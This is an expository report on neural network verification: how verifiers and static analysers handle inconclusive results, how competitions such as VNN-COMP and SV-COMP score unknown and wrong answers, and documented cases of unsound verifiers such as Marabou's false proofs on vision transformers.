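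The total also looks better because of one easy benchmark, safeNLP, which contributes 1,080 instances, almost a third of the track. α,β-CROWN settled all of them. Without safeNLP, the share of instances that α,β-CROWN left unsettled rises to 9.1%. The share may be even higher for an engineer with a new network, because the competitors vote on which benchmarks enter the regular track and can tune their tools to them beforehand.

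König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, tested older tools with their default settings, as an ordinary user would. Five of the tools ran on CPUs and were given 2,500 robustness questions about ReLU networks that classify handwritten digits. At least one tool settled 1,913 of the questions, but only 42 were settled by all five. An "unknown" from one tool is therefore weak evidence that another will fail too.

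### How much the splitting contributes

SuperSimple, a 2026 entrant that Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University wrote as a baseline, works without branch and bound. It first runs an attack, which follows the network's gradients to search for a counterexample. If that fails, it computes bounds with CROWN and then α-CROWN. If those fail too, it returns "unknown".

It settled 1,551 instances, or 46%. It found 1,007 violations, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, 27% as many. The results for individual benchmarks, from Ladner and colleagues, vary widely:

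| Benchmark | Proofs: SuperSimple | Proofs: α,β-CROWN | Violations: SuperSimple | Violations: α,β-CROWN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| malbeware (malware detection) | 120 | 121 | 29 | 29 |
| CORA (image classification) | 21 | 25 | 126 | 127 |
| Distribution shift (altered digits) | 53 | 64 | 8 | 8 |
| safeNLP (sentence classification) | 161 | 418 | 662 | 662 |
| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 54 | 139 | 38 | 47 |
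| linearizenn (control) | 14 | 59 | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-100 (image classification) | 0 | 127 | 33 | 33 |

Bounds and an attack are almost sufficient on malbeware, so it is a poor test of a complete method. safeNLP is more informative. Its networks have a single hidden layer of 128 ReLU nodes, yet SuperSimple missed more than half of the proofs. In those 257 instances, it returned "unknown" for true properties that a better method could prove within 20 seconds.

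Most instances in the CORA benchmark are either easy or intractable. The number SuperSimple solved was within five of α,β-CROWN's, but both left about 30 of the 180 instances unsolved. The benchmark allows only about 30 seconds per instance, which leaves little time for splitting.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of branch and bound, because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor, while α,β-CROWN had one and uses additional techniques for tightening bounds. The hardware should matter little on small networks such as those in safeNLP, but it may explain much of the gap on CIFAR-100, where SuperSimple proved nothing.

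### When more time does not help

In a larger study, which supplied one of the competition's benchmarks, α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images on each of six image classifiers. The classifiers' designers had trained them to be easier to verify. Ladner and colleagues report that 2,994 of the 60,000 tasks (4.99%) still timed out under this generous limit. The rate ranged from 1.32% to 14.33% across the networks. The timeouts alone used more than 800 hours.

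These unknowns can make it impossible to tell which of two networks is more robust. Two of the six networks classify CIFAR-10 images and were tested against the same small pixel changes. α,β-CROWN proved 66.04% of the test images robust for the narrower network and 60.28% for the wider one. These shares are lower limits, because it timed out on another 6.58% and 14.33% of the images, respectively. If all of those images were robust too, the shares would be 72.62% and 74.61%, and the wider network would be more robust.

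Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, tested whether such long limits are worth the computing time. Cutting the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds reduced the total verification time for one group of CIFAR-10 networks from 1,311 hours to 208, and for another from 1,585 to 227. The best available trade-offs between ordinary accuracy and proved robustness stayed the same. This is consistent with the doubling of cases, since the last 900 seconds add only a few rounds of splits. The shorter limit is the sensible choice for a benchmark, though an engineer who needs a proof about one particular input may still want the longer one.

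### What predicts a timeout

Troxell and colleagues looked for measurable features of an instance that are associated with timeouts. They added 120 instances from two older competition benchmarks to their own 225 and settled on five quantities: the smallest margin found by sampling, the looseness of interval bounds relative to that margin, the share of unstable nodes, the variety of local behaviour within the input set, and the number of inputs to which the margin is sensitive.

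The looseness measure is

(M − L) / |M|

where M is the smallest sampled margin and L is the lower limit on the margin from interval arithmetic. (The paper adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero.) For "y ≤ 0.6" in the worked example, M is 0.1 and L is −0.4, so the measure is 5. For the last 16 of 90 instances about digit classifiers, it was at least 200,000, and Troxell and colleagues suggest that this looseness was the main obstacle.

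The measure of sensitivity takes the gradient g of the margin, which records how strongly each input affects it, and computes

(sum of |gᵢ|)² / (sum of gᵢ²)

The result is 1 if a single input matters and r if r inputs matter equally. In the second older benchmark, seven consecutive instances all had values above 1,000, and at most two of the five tools could prove each one. When sensitivity was concentrated in few inputs, the share of unstable nodes had little effect on the timeout rate. Many unstable nodes are apparently a problem mainly when many inputs influence the network's output.

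The paper rejected the number of parameters as a predictor of difficulty because it does not distinguish easy large networks from hard small ones. In one test with polynomial networks, α,β-CROWN solved all five instances in every group as the hidden layer grew from 50 to 500 nodes. Moving the input set closer to the boundary between two classes had a much larger effect. α,β-CROWN again solved all five instances with a gap of 0.005, but only one with a gap of 0.0001. The solved instances took less than 10 seconds on average, against a limit of 300, so here too an instance tended to finish early or not at all.

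These are associations in a modest sample, and Troxell and colleagues do not present the five quantities as a full explanation. They also ran all the tools without graphics processors, which probably added timeouts for tools designed to use them. Still, a user can check these measures after a timeout. If the intervals are very loose, a better relaxation is needed. A margin close to zero means that a small change to the input set could make the property false.

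### Large networks and language models

The networks in VNN-COMP 2026 range from a few hundred parameters to the 138 million in VGG-16, an image classifier. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG-16 but left 77 undecided for vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters. Difficulty depends on the network's operations and the property being checked, as well as on size. Memory use does grow with size, and *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) adapts methods for training large models that split one network across several processors.

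With language models, it is also hard to define the set of inputs to check. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so there are about 4 × 10³⁷ possible texts of eight tokens. Verifiers usually work instead with a small region around the lists of numbers that represent one text inside the model. This region excludes most texts and consists mostly of points that don't correspond to any text.

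In safeNLP, the competition's language benchmark, a language model turns sentences into lists of numbers, and the verifier examines only the small classifier that takes those lists as input. A proof therefore does not cover the behaviour of the larger language model.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) analyses all 124 million parameters of GPT-2. It tests whether the predicted next token stays the same under small changes to the internal representation of a text, using 50 samples at each of three sizes of change. At a size of 0.002, it certified 54% of the samples with a safety factor of 1.5 on its error estimate. Random sampling and attacks contradicted some certificates issued with that factor. A factor of 2 removed all the known failures but lowered the certification rate to 40%. Even so, a factor tuned on samples cannot rule out a counterexample that the samples missed,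 so these certificates are not proofs of the kind a sound verifier provides.

Other work reformulates the problem. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) seeks limits on probabilities, and *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explores the use of simpler machines that assign a weight to each text. Searching every possible text is still infeasible for the large language models in everyday use.

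## How tools report alarms they cannot confirm

Programs that check ordinary software also fail to prove some true statements, and engineers have dealt with their inconclusive results for much longer. Some static analysers, which examine source code without running it, compute a range for each variable that is certain to contain all its possible values, much as bound propagation does for the nodes of a network. The analyser then checks each operation that could fail, such as a division or an array access. If the ranges rule out a failure, the operation is safe. Otherwise, the analyser prints an alarm, even though the values that would cause the failure may never occur.

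### From a failed proof to an alarm

Astrée, built by French researchers, checks C programs for run-time errors such as division by zero, numbers too large for their type and accesses outside an array. *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* (Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues, 2003) describes its two modes. In the first, the analyser computes ranges and other facts that hold on every run, and prints no warnings. In the second, it goes through the program again and uses those facts to print a warning for every operation that might fail. If the analyser is sound, an empty list of warnings proves that the program has no such errors, while a warning means only that the analyser could not prove the operation safe.

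Two Airbus engineers, Delmas and Souyris (2007), describe a false alarm that Astrée raised on a program that formats messages. A loop in the program reads a table at a position found by adding a starting point, between 0 and 1,117, to a counter, between 0 and 341. Adding the two intervals gives positions up to 1,458, but the table holds valid data only up to position 1,118, so Astrée raised an alarm. In the real program, high starting points occur only with short lists, so the counter stays small and no run reads past 1,118. The intervals did not record this link between the two numbers, just as they did not record the link between h₁ and h₂ in the worked example.

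One alarm can also hide another. Suppose a program writes to position i of a four-element array, where i may be anything from 0 to 10, and then divides 1 by a variable x that equals 1. Astrée raises an alarm only for the write. A write beyond the end of the array could overwrite x with 0, and the division would then fail. Astrée doesn't report this because, after the first alarm, it continues its analysis with only the error-free values of i, 0 to 3. The lack of an alarm on the division therefore shows that the division is safe only if the alarm on the write is false. For this reason, Delmas and Souyris insist that anyone who wants a proof has to investigate every alarm.

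Polyspace Code Prover, a commercial analyser from MathWorks, colours each operation in the source code according to what it could prove. An operation is green if the tool proved it safe, red if the tool proved that it fails every time the program reaches it, and orange if the tool could prove neither. Red is a stronger verdict than "violated" is for a network, where a single bad input is enough. A division that fails for one input in a million is orange, and so is a division that never fails but that the tool could not prove safe.

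### How far Airbus reduced the count

Blanchet and colleagues started from a program that had run for ten years without a run-time error, so they could presume that any alarms about it were false. Their initial analyser gave 1,200 false alarms on their main program, which had 132,000 lines of C. They estimated that, for a program of a few hundred thousand lines, clearing the false alarms by hand would take several person-years even at a false alarm rate of 5%.

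Astrée's developers traced sample alarms back to where the analysis had lost precision, then improved the analyser. Some improvements recorded relations between variables, such as limits on the sum or difference of two of them, for the same reason that some network verifiers relax nodes jointly. A single improvement often removed dozens or hundreds of alarms, because an imprecise range for one variable affects everything the program computes from it. The number of alarms fell to 11, and to 3 for some versions of the program. AbsInt, which sells Astrée, dates the first complete proof for an Airbus flight-control program of this size to the same year. According to the Astrée project's website, the aircraft was the A340.

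For larger programs, the later paper *Static Analysis of Run-Time Errors in Embedded Real-Time Parallel C Programs* (2012) reports zero false alarms on Airbus control software of up to a million lines. It also notes that Astrée accepts many C programs but cannot analyse most of them precisely. Astrée's developers had kept adding methods until the false alarms disappeared on one family of programs, so the result is good evidence only for that family.

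Delmas and Souyris show what the work looks like for a user. Their program had about 200,000 lines, and each full analysis took about 6 hours:

| Change before the run | Alarms |
| --- | --- |
| None | 467 |
| New option that makes Astrée widen growing ranges less often | 327 |
| Separate analysis for each table position in one widely used function | 11 |
| End of the process | 0 |

The first change needed help from Astrée's developers because users had no setting that could fix the problem. A small piece of code that appeared throughout the program greatly widened the ranges Astrée computed. It turned an input range of about −5,000 to 6,700 into an output range of −1 million to 1.4 million, and a second copy of the code widened that to the largest range the number format allows. The second change was a hint from the user, which works like a split in branch and bound. The function divides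 by the difference between neighbouring table entries. This difference is never 0, but Astrée could establish that only by taking the positions one at a time.

### Working through an alarm

The most direct way to check an alarm is to look for an input that makes the program fail. An alarm from Astrée gives the line, the chain of function calls that leads to it and the range of values that triggered the alarm, but no input, so the engineer has to find one. A crash confirms that the error is real, while a normal run only shows that one input is harmless.

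If no failure turns up, the engineer looks for the source of the imprecision. Delmas and Souyris trace the data backwards from the alarm to the point where a variable's range grows abruptly without good reason. They copy the code at that point into a small test program, which Astrée can analyse quickly, and try settings and hints until the alarm disappears. Then they apply the solution to the full program. They start with alarms in frequently used functions and alarms early in the data flow, since these tend to cause others.

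A more precise analysis cannot remove a true alarm, and one of the last 11 was true. The program divided 460,800 by the sum of two hardware readings, after checking that each was at least 25. But the hardware can change a reading between the check and the division, so the sum could be 0. Clearing such an alarm requires changing the code, for instance by copying the readings before checking them, or showing that the hardware never behaves this way. Delmas and Souyris do not describe how the last 11 alarms disappeared.

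Engineers can also add their justifications to the analysis as assumptions. Delmas and Souyris specified in Astrée that sines and cosines lie between −1 and 1, and supplied a range for every hardware input. Kastner et al. (2010) write that false alarms can be eliminated only by combining a precise analyser with such annotations. However, the analyser does not check the annotations, so a "zero alarms" result can be a false proof if any of them is wrong.

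Changing the code is easiest early in development. Blanchet and colleagues could not ask for changes, partly because altering certified code means paying to certify it again. *Extended Static Checking for Java* (Flanagan, Leino and colleagues, 2002) presents ESC/Java, a tool that programmers can run as they write. In the paper's introductory example, the tool gives five warnings about a 24-line program. Three concern references that might be null, and go away once the programmer states that they never are. The other two concern array positions. They remain after a similar statement and lead the programmer to two real mistakes, a loop that counts from 1 instead of 0 and a removal from a collection that may be empty.

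### Missing errors on purpose

ESC/Java's designers reduced false alarms by letting the tool miss errors, which Astrée's designers did not allow. ESC/Java does not check whether a sum grows too large for its type, because that check produced many spurious warnings. By default, it also follows each loop for only one round plus one more test of the loop's condition, so it misses errors that first appear later. On a 41,000-line program, following loops for two rounds took 20% longer and gave one new warning of plausible interest. Five rounds doubled the time and gave no new non-spurious warnings.

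This is a reasonable tradeoff for a tool that looks for bugs. Flanagan and colleagues argue that a checker succeeds if it finds enough errors to be worth using, and they point out that testing and code review are unsound too. But they also state plainly that a run without warnings does not mean that the program is free of bugs.

ESC/Java warns the user that it may not have checked a routine fully if it spends more than five minutes on the routine or finds more than ten possible errors there. Only one of the 2,331 routines in the large program exceeded the time limit. ESC/Java gives no such warning when it cuts a loop short. Kiniry, Morkan and Denby later extended the tool's successor, ESC/Java2, to warn users wherever its reasoning might be unsound or incomplete.

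In *In Defense of Soundiness*, Livshits, Sridharan and colleagues (2015) wrote that they knew of no realistic tool for analysing whole programs without deliberate omissions. They proposed the word "soundy" for an analyser that handles most of a language soundly but leaves out specific features that experts know to be difficult. For example, JavaScript's `eval` runs text as code. If an analyser cannot work out the text in advance, it can only be sound by allowing for `eval` to do anything, but many analysers treat it as doing nothing.

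The manifesto defends this practice but objects to hiding it. It asks authors to identify each unsound choice, explain its general consequences and measure its effect on the programs they test, for instance by comparing the analysis with the programs' behavior at run time. Livshits and colleagues consider it useless to call a tool sound except for `eval` if nearly every large program uses `eval`. Astrée avoids this problem by accepting only a subset of C that excludes recursion and dynamic memory allocation, features that embedded software seldom uses.

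### NIST's test for sound analysers

A claim of soundness is itself open to testing. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) devised the Ockham Sound Analysis Criteria for this purpose. Delaitre, Black and colleagues (2023), in *SATE VI Report*, give the second version. A "site" is a place in the code where a given error might occur, and a "finding" is a definite statement that a site has the error or does not. To pass:

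1. The tool's makers must claim that it is sound.
2. It must produce findings for at least 75% of the sites, for at least one class of error and one test case.
3. It must not produce a single incorrect finding.

The tool may also leave a site undecided. In *SATE VI Ockham Sound Analysis Criteria*, Black writes that "I don't know" and false positives are acceptable because program analysis is undecidable. The NIST rules for the first version are stricter about vague language. At best, evaluators don't count a statement that a site is "likely" to have an error, and they may treat it as wrong.

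NIST ran Astrée and the open-source analyser Frama-C on Juliet, a collection of small C programs with deliberate bugs and a list of their locations. The evaluators checked whether each tool's warnings included every listed bug. They compared 36,316 Astrée alarms with 18,954 buggy sites, and 42,056 Frama-C warnings with 18,826. Both tools passed, although the first comparisons had produced thousands of mismatches. Investigating these exposed thousands of mistakes in Juliet's list of bugs.

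The result supports the claim that these tools rarely miss errors, but it does not measure how useful they are, because a tool that printed a warning at every site would also have passed the comparison. The 75% rule should exclude such a tool, but NIST did not count the sites, so it could not calculate the percentage. Delaitre and colleagues believed that both tools met the rule because they gave thousands of warnings. That is weak support, since a warning may be false, and the definite findings of this kind of analyser are the sites where it gives no warning.

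The totals also don't give a rate of false alarms, because one bug can cause several valid alarms. The evaluators found 1,450 unlisted alarms that were consequences of listed bugs. In 114 test cases with two listed flaws, Frama-C stopped after reporting the first, and the evaluators excused the missing warning for the second. The rules permit such exceptions if NIST publishes them.

### What an "unknown" should contain

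A network verifier usually checks one property per run, so its "unknown" corresponds to a single orange check in Polyspace. A "violated" verdict normally comes with a counterexample, which spares the user most of the triage described above, and competition rules penalise "violated" verdicts that lack one. However, a bare "unknown" gives the user less information than an Astrée alarm, which at least includes a location and a range.

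The worked example shows what a better report could look like. Suppose a verifier tries to prove "y ≤ 0.6" with interval bounds, repeatedly cutting the input range in half, and runs out of time after three of the five cuts it needs. It could report:

| Item | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Reason | Time limit reached; no crash or unsupported operation |
| Best bound | y is at most 0.75; the largest output found by running the network is 0.5 |
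| Unresolved inputs | x between 0.5 and 0.75 |
| Effort | Three cuts, with the time used, the hardware and the settings |

An engineer learns from this that the true maximum is between 0.5 and 0.75. The run failed to prove "y ≤ 0.6" but proved "y ≤ 0.8". It also proved the original property for seven eighths of the input range, so further testing can concentrate on the rest. That fraction doesn't measure how often the unresolved inputs occur in use, so the report should give the unresolved region as well as its size. The record of effort helps the engineer decide whether to run the tool again, especially if it shows how quickly the bound was improving.

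The unresolved region is harder to describe when a verifier splits on ReLU nodes, because each open case is a list of nodes fixed as active or inactive, which means little to a user. The verifier could translate each list into limits on the inputs, though these would usually enclose some resolved inputs too. It could also supply a few sample inputs from each open case.

Current tools already have much of this information. During a search, α,β-CROWN logs its worst remaining bound and the number of cases it has visited, and the method in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* saves its unresolved cases. But the result a tool submits to VNN-COMP is a single word, plus an input if the word is "sat", with no place for a bound or an unresolved region. Makers of static analysers have gone further towards a common report. At NIST's 2019 workshop, all those present said their tools supported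 SARIF, a shared format for warnings, or soon would.

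## How competitions score unknown and wrong answers

VNN-COMP scores each run by its one-word result. Under the rules described by Ladner and colleagues, a tool gains 10 points for a correct verdict, whether "proved" or "violated", and loses 150 for an incorrect one. "Unknown", a timeout and a crash all score 0. One wrong answer therefore cancels 15 right ones. On safeNLP in 2026, the tool nnenum gave 841 correct answers and 54 incorrect ones, and finished with 310 points out of a possible 10,800.

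### When a guess pays

Suppose a verifier is about to run out of time with neither a proof nor a counterexample. Its developers could program it to answer "proved" anyway. If p is the chance that the organisers mark this answer as incorrect, the expected score is

10(1 − p) − 150p = 10 − 160p

This is positive when p is below 1/16, or 6.25%. "Unknown" scores 0, so a developer who cares only about points should let the tool guess when p is below that threshold.

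The p in this formula is the chance that a "proved" verdict is refuted, which can be lower than the chance that it is wrong. The organisers usually don't know the right answer, and they mark a "proved" verdict as incorrect only if another tool submits a valid counterexample. So p is the chance that the property is false, multiplied by the chance that another tool then finds a violation. If other tools find half of all violations, guessing "proved" raises the expected score as long as the property has less than a 12.5% chance of being false. If they find one in ten, that limit rises to 62.5%. If they find fewer than one in sixteen, guessing raises the expected score even when the property is certainly false.

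The penalty for a false proof is therefore weakest where a proof is most useful. Attacks tend to miss violations that occupy a very small part of the input set, so a false proof in such a case will probably go unpenalized. A verifier isn't needed to discover the problem when many inputs break a property, because an attack will probably find one of them.

VNN-COMP's method of adding up points weakens the penalty further. The organisers divide a tool's points on each benchmark by those of the best tool, so that every benchmark contributes up to 100 points to the final score. A wrong answer removes 83 of those points on the VGG-16 benchmark, which has 18 instances, but only 1.4 on safeNLP, which has 1,080. The results tables also turn negative totals into 0, so a tool that cannot solve any instance of a benchmark loses no points by guessing on all of them.

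In the 2026 regular track, a program that answered "proved" to every question without analysing the network would have scored 100 on each of the four benchmarks where nobody found a violation. On linearizenn, where 59 of 60 properties held, it would have scored (590 − 150)/600, or 73. These 473 points would have put it ahead of SobolBox (451) and just behind nnenum (489). The organisers would surely notice such an entry, but a tool that guessed only on its hardest instances would be much harder to notice.

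SobolBox comes close to doing this openly, since its "unsat" answers rest on samples. On two benchmarks, its answers agreed with those of tools that had proofs, and it earned the same full marks, so the scores do not show which tools had proofs.

Most developers are more likely to be tempted by a shortcut, such as ignoring rounding errors, than by a deliberate guess. Bak, Liu and Johnson (2021), in *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)*, note that arithmetic which guards against rounding errors can be up to 64 times slower than ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. A tool that uses the slower arithmetic gets no extra points and may time out more often, while a tool that uses the faster kind loses points only if its rounding errors lead to a false proof that a rival can refute.

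### Who carries the burden of proof

The first competition, in 2020, had no winner, and each team ran its tool on its own hardware. In 2021 the organisers ran all the tools themselves and set the penalty for an incorrect answer at 100 points, so a guess was worthwhile only if its chance of being marked wrong was below 1 in 11. They did not require counterexamples, so when one tool answered "proved" and another answered "violated", they had to decide which answer to believe.

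Bak and colleagues considered two methods for deciding which answer is correct when tools disagree. Voting treats the majority answer as correct. "Odd one out" treats an answer as incorrect only if a single tool gives it and all the others disagree. If several tools are on each side, or if only two tools finish and they contradict each other, the instance doesn't count. The choice of method could affect third place, because OVAL had 582.0 points and ERAN had 581.1 under one way of correcting for start-up time. The organisers gave third place to both. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (Brix, Müller and colleagues, 2023) describes the 2021 rule as a majority vote, although the original report used odd one out for its published benchmark scores.

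Both methods can penalize the only tool that is right. If four tools share a mistake and answer "proved", while a fifth finds a real violation, the fifth loses 100 points and the others gain 10 each. Running the network once on the fifth tool's input would confirm the violation. Bak and colleagues acknowledged that the tool that disagreed might be correct and suggested requiring counterexamples in future.

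The organisers made this change the next year. Müller, Brix and colleagues (2022), in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)*, introduced a standard format for counterexamples and required any tool that reports a violation to supply a valid one. If it does, every tool that answered "proved" counts as wrong; otherwise, the tool that reported the violation does. The organisers later raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 100 to 150 points, and in 2025 they dropped the bonus for the fastest correct answers, which had also rewarded hasty answers.

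This rule is much better than a vote because a valid counterexample is real evidence, unlike a majority. It also gives developers good reason to search for violations, since each one earns 10 points and leaves every rival with a false proof 160 points worse off than if that proof had been believed. But the rule requires no evidence for a "proved" verdict. The verdict stands unless someone refutes it, so the number of "unsat" results in a competition table is a count of unrefuted claims.

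An unrefuted claim can also lower the scores of more cautious tools. On the vision transformer benchmark, ACT's 200 reported proofs set the maximum at 2,000 points, which reduced α,β-CROWN's score for 123 proofs from 100 to 61.5. If some of ACT's other 77 proofs are false, α,β-CROWN lost some of those points for correctly returning "unknown".

The designers of a few benchmarks, such as the one built from 3-SAT puzzles, know every answer in advance. Kaulen and colleagues said in 2025 that the organisers would explore using these answers to judge results, and the 2026 report repeats the plan.

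### Near misses and the 2025 double evaluation

A counterexample counts only if it breaks the property when the organisers run the network on it in ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running trained networks. Different machines can round numbers differently, so an output slightly above a limit on one machine may be slightly below it on another. In 2025, for the first time, the organisers found counterexamples that broke a property on one kind of hardware but not on another.

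Kaulen and colleagues responded by scoring the same runs twice. First, they accepted a counterexample only if it violated the property in the organisers' own environment. The second time, they also accepted counterexamples that came within one millionth of violating it.

| | Zero tolerance | Tolerance of one millionth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incorrect results, SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| Incorrect results, all other tools | 7 | 58 |
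| Incorrect results, total | 62 | 495 |
| Score of α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 (first) | 1,600.0 (first) |
| Score of NNV | 796.4 (fifth) | 697.3 (sixth) |
| Score of nnenum | 740.3 (sixth) | 740.8 (fifth) |

The more lenient check produced eight times as many errors because it was lenient only towards counterexamples. For each additional counterexample it accepted, any proofs other tools had claimed on the same instance were scored as incorrect. The number of violations credited to each tool did not change. All 433 additional errors were "proved" verdicts that the first evaluation had accepted.

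Those 433 verdicts are not necessarily false proofs. In the worked example, "y ≤ 0.5" is true, but the output reaches the limit exactly at x = 0.5. A checker with a tolerance of one millionth would accept this input as a counterexample and penalise every tool that had correctly proved the statement. But a checker with zero tolerance can reject a genuine counterexample because of a rounding difference, and so leave a false proof unpenalised. The two totals show how much the count of wrong answers depends on the checking rule, especially for a tool like SobolBox, but neither is the true number of false proofs.

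For 2026, the organisers adopted a rule with two classes of acceptable counterexample:

1. The input must satisfy the input constraints of the original question exactly.
2. The organisers compute the output in a fixed environment: ONNX Runtime 1.26.0, ONNX 1.21.0 and Python 3.12, on the CPU of the machine type that the tool's developers chose.
3. If this output meets the conditions for a violation exactly, the counterexample is "correct". It earns 10 points, and the organisers can use it to penalise rival proofs.
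4. If the output misses those conditions by at most 0.0001, the counterexample is "correct with tolerance". It also earns 10 points, but the organisers cannot use it against a proof.

Ladner and colleagues object to the earlier use of tolerances partly because it could count two contradictory answers as correct. The new rule can still award both full points. For "y ≤ 0.5", a tool that submits x = 0.5 and a tool that proves the statement would each earn 10 points. A false alarm can therefore get full marks if the property holds by a very small margin. This seems a reasonable trade-off for no longer penalizing the correct proof, although the new tolerance is a hundred times wider than the one tried in 2025.

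The organisers call the rule a compromise and admit its limitations. The reference run also rounds its numbers, so its output may differ from the exact result that many verification methods assume. A counterexample very close to the limit can move from one class to the other because of small numerical details. Using fixed software makes the competition's decisions repeatable, but does not show whether such a counterexample would be valid on a different system.

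### How SV-COMP scores ordinary software verifiers

The Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP), which tests verifiers for ordinary programs, doesn't have to wait for a rival to expose a mistake. Each of its tasks comes with an expected verdict. Beyer and Strejček, in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)*, describe the 2026 edition, which had 38,133 tasks in C and Java. Its points differ from those of VNN-COMP in several ways:

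| | VNN-COMP 2026 | SV-COMP 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct proof | +10 | +2 |
| Correct violation | +10 | +1 |
| False proof | −150, if a rival refutes it | −32 |
| False alarm | −150 | −16 |
| Unknown | 0 | 0 |
| A guess of "proved" pays if | the chance of refutation is below 1/16 | the chance of error is below 1/17 |
| Lowest score for a set of tasks | 0 | no fixed floor |

The thresholds for a guess are almost the same, but they apply to different events. SV-COMP deducts points for a false proof even if no other tool finds the bug. A tool's total can also fall far below zero. COASTAL, an older tool that its developers no longer enter, finished the Java category with −13,809 points out of a possible 2,821.

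SV-COMP often requires a verifier to support its verdict with a witness, a file that separate programs called validators use to check the verdict. For a violation, the witness describes how the program goes wrong. For a proof, it records useful facts, such as a condition that holds in every iteration of a loop. If no validator confirms the witness, a correct verdict scores 0, the same as "unknown". This rule makes guessing much less attractive, because a lucky guess comes with no argument for a validator to confirm.

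The requirement can also lower the scores of legitimate tools. In the largest C category, ESBMC-kind earned points for 7,273 tasks but none for another 2,456 correct answers, a quarter of its correct total, because no validator confirmed them. In 2026 the organisers cut the validators' time limit for proofs from 15 minutes to 5, a third of the verifiers' limit. They wanted verifiers to produce witnesses that are much easier to check than the original task is to solve.

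SV-COMP doesn't require evidence for every proof. It doesn't support witnesses for proofs about memory safety, for example, or for some programs with arrays or floating-point numbers. For multithreaded programs, it accepts them only as a trial that doesn't affect the score, if at all. In these categories a "proved" verdict only has to match the expected one, so the 1 in 17 threshold applies in full.

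Validators also make mistakes, and SV-COMP ranks them in a separate track. The organisers often lack a known answer in this track, so they use a vote in which at least two validators must reach a decision and at least 75% of them must agree. This vote has the same weakness as the one VNN-COMP abandoned, and Beyer and Strejček acknowledge that the resulting error counts may not be completely objective.

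Knowing the answers in advance may also make tools look more reliable than they are on new programs. SV-COMP's tasks are public, and before the final evaluation teams can submit their tools repeatedly, inspect the results and fix bugs. The overall winner for C programs, UAutomizer, earned points on 16,550 tasks and gave only 3 false proofs and 7 false alarms, but this record partly reflects practice on the same tasks. VNN-COMP is stricter in this respect. In 2025, teams had to choose their tools' settings before the organisers published the final test sets.

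SV-COMP also penalizes a false proof twice as heavily as a false alarm, which suits a contest about correctness, and its results list the two in separate columns. VNN-COMP deducts 150 points for either and reports them in a single total that also includes missing counterexamples. In 2026 that total was 1,135, of which 955 belonged to Agate, a new tool whose developer reported a bug that produced invalid counterexamples. The total is therefore a poor measure of how often verifiers produce false proofs.

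Raising the penalty would not solve VNN-COMP's main problem. If a correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses c, guessing raises the expected score when the chance of refutation is below 10/(10 + c). To discourage guesses with a one in a million chance of refutation, c would have to be about 10 million, and a single software bug could then decide the competition. Even that penalty would not deter a false "proved" verdict that no rival could refute. A better remedy is to require evidence for "proved" verdicts too, which the VNN-COMP organisers name as a longer-term goal.

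## Cases in which verifiers were wrong

A false proof can go unnoticed until somebody looks for it. In the best-documented cases, either a rival team found the mistake or researchers found it by running the verifier on problems whose answers they already knew.

### Marabou and the vision transformers

Marabou, a verifier from Stanford University and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, reported proofs for all 200 instances in the vision transformer benchmark at VNN-COMP 2023. The only other tool with results there, α,β-CROWN, proved 79. Nobody submitted a counterexample, so Marabou got the full 100 points for the benchmark and finished second overall, with no penalties.

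After the competition, the α,β-CROWN team discovered that Marabou's results were unsound. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023) explains that Marabou handled these networks in two stages. It first computed bounds in the style of DeepPoly, then passed the remaining problem to Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program. If Gurobi found that no point met the definition of a counterexample, it reported "infeasible", which Marabou treated as proof that the property holds. But Gurobi could also report "infeasible" when a counterexample should exist.

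The exact fault remains unknown. Marabou's developers suspected the interaction between their tool and the part of Gurobi that handles quadratic problems, which arise because transformers multiply computed values together. The mistake could be in either program. The version of Marabou that entered the 2024 competition did not support vision transformers.

Brix and colleagues added a note to the results but left the ranking unchanged. Without those 100 points, Marabou would have come fourth, behind PyRAT and NeuralSAT. α,β-CROWN, which won anyway, would have scored 100 on the benchmark instead of 39.5.

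The design of the benchmark made the error hard to catch. Its creators, the α,β-CROWN team, had removed every image that a simple method could prove robust, and every image for which an attack with 1,000 random starts found a counterexample. The remaining images were difficult to verify, but there were hardly any for which a rival tool could find a counterexample. The benchmark's description in the 2026 report by Ladner and colleagues includes a warning that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers.

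Many of Marabou's 200 conclusions were probably true, since α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the benchmark's 200 properties in 2026, but none of them counted as a proof. In a later test on small transformers, the same version of Marabou also "proved" 19 of 20 properties that the testers knew to be false.

### Misread constraints

NeuralSAT, a verifier from George Mason University, received 35 penalties in 2023. A footnote in the competition report attributes all of them to incorrectly parsed constraints in nn4sys, a benchmark of networks for databases and video streaming. But the report's tables show that NeuralSAT had 83 proofs and no penalties on nn4sys, and that all 35 penalties came from a traffic-sign benchmark. NNV was the only tool with penalties on nn4sys, where it received 8, so the footnote seems to name either the wrong benchmark or the wrong tool.

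A parsing error is plausible in any case. Ladner and colleagues write that the format used at the time, VNN-LIB 1.0, had no well-defined syntax and no standard parser, so each team wrote its own. A tool that misreads a question can reason correctly and still give a wrong answer. In the worked example, a verifier that read "y ≤ 0.4" as "y ≤ 4" would correctly prove that y ≤ 4, but the user would take this as proof that y ≤ 0.4, which is false.

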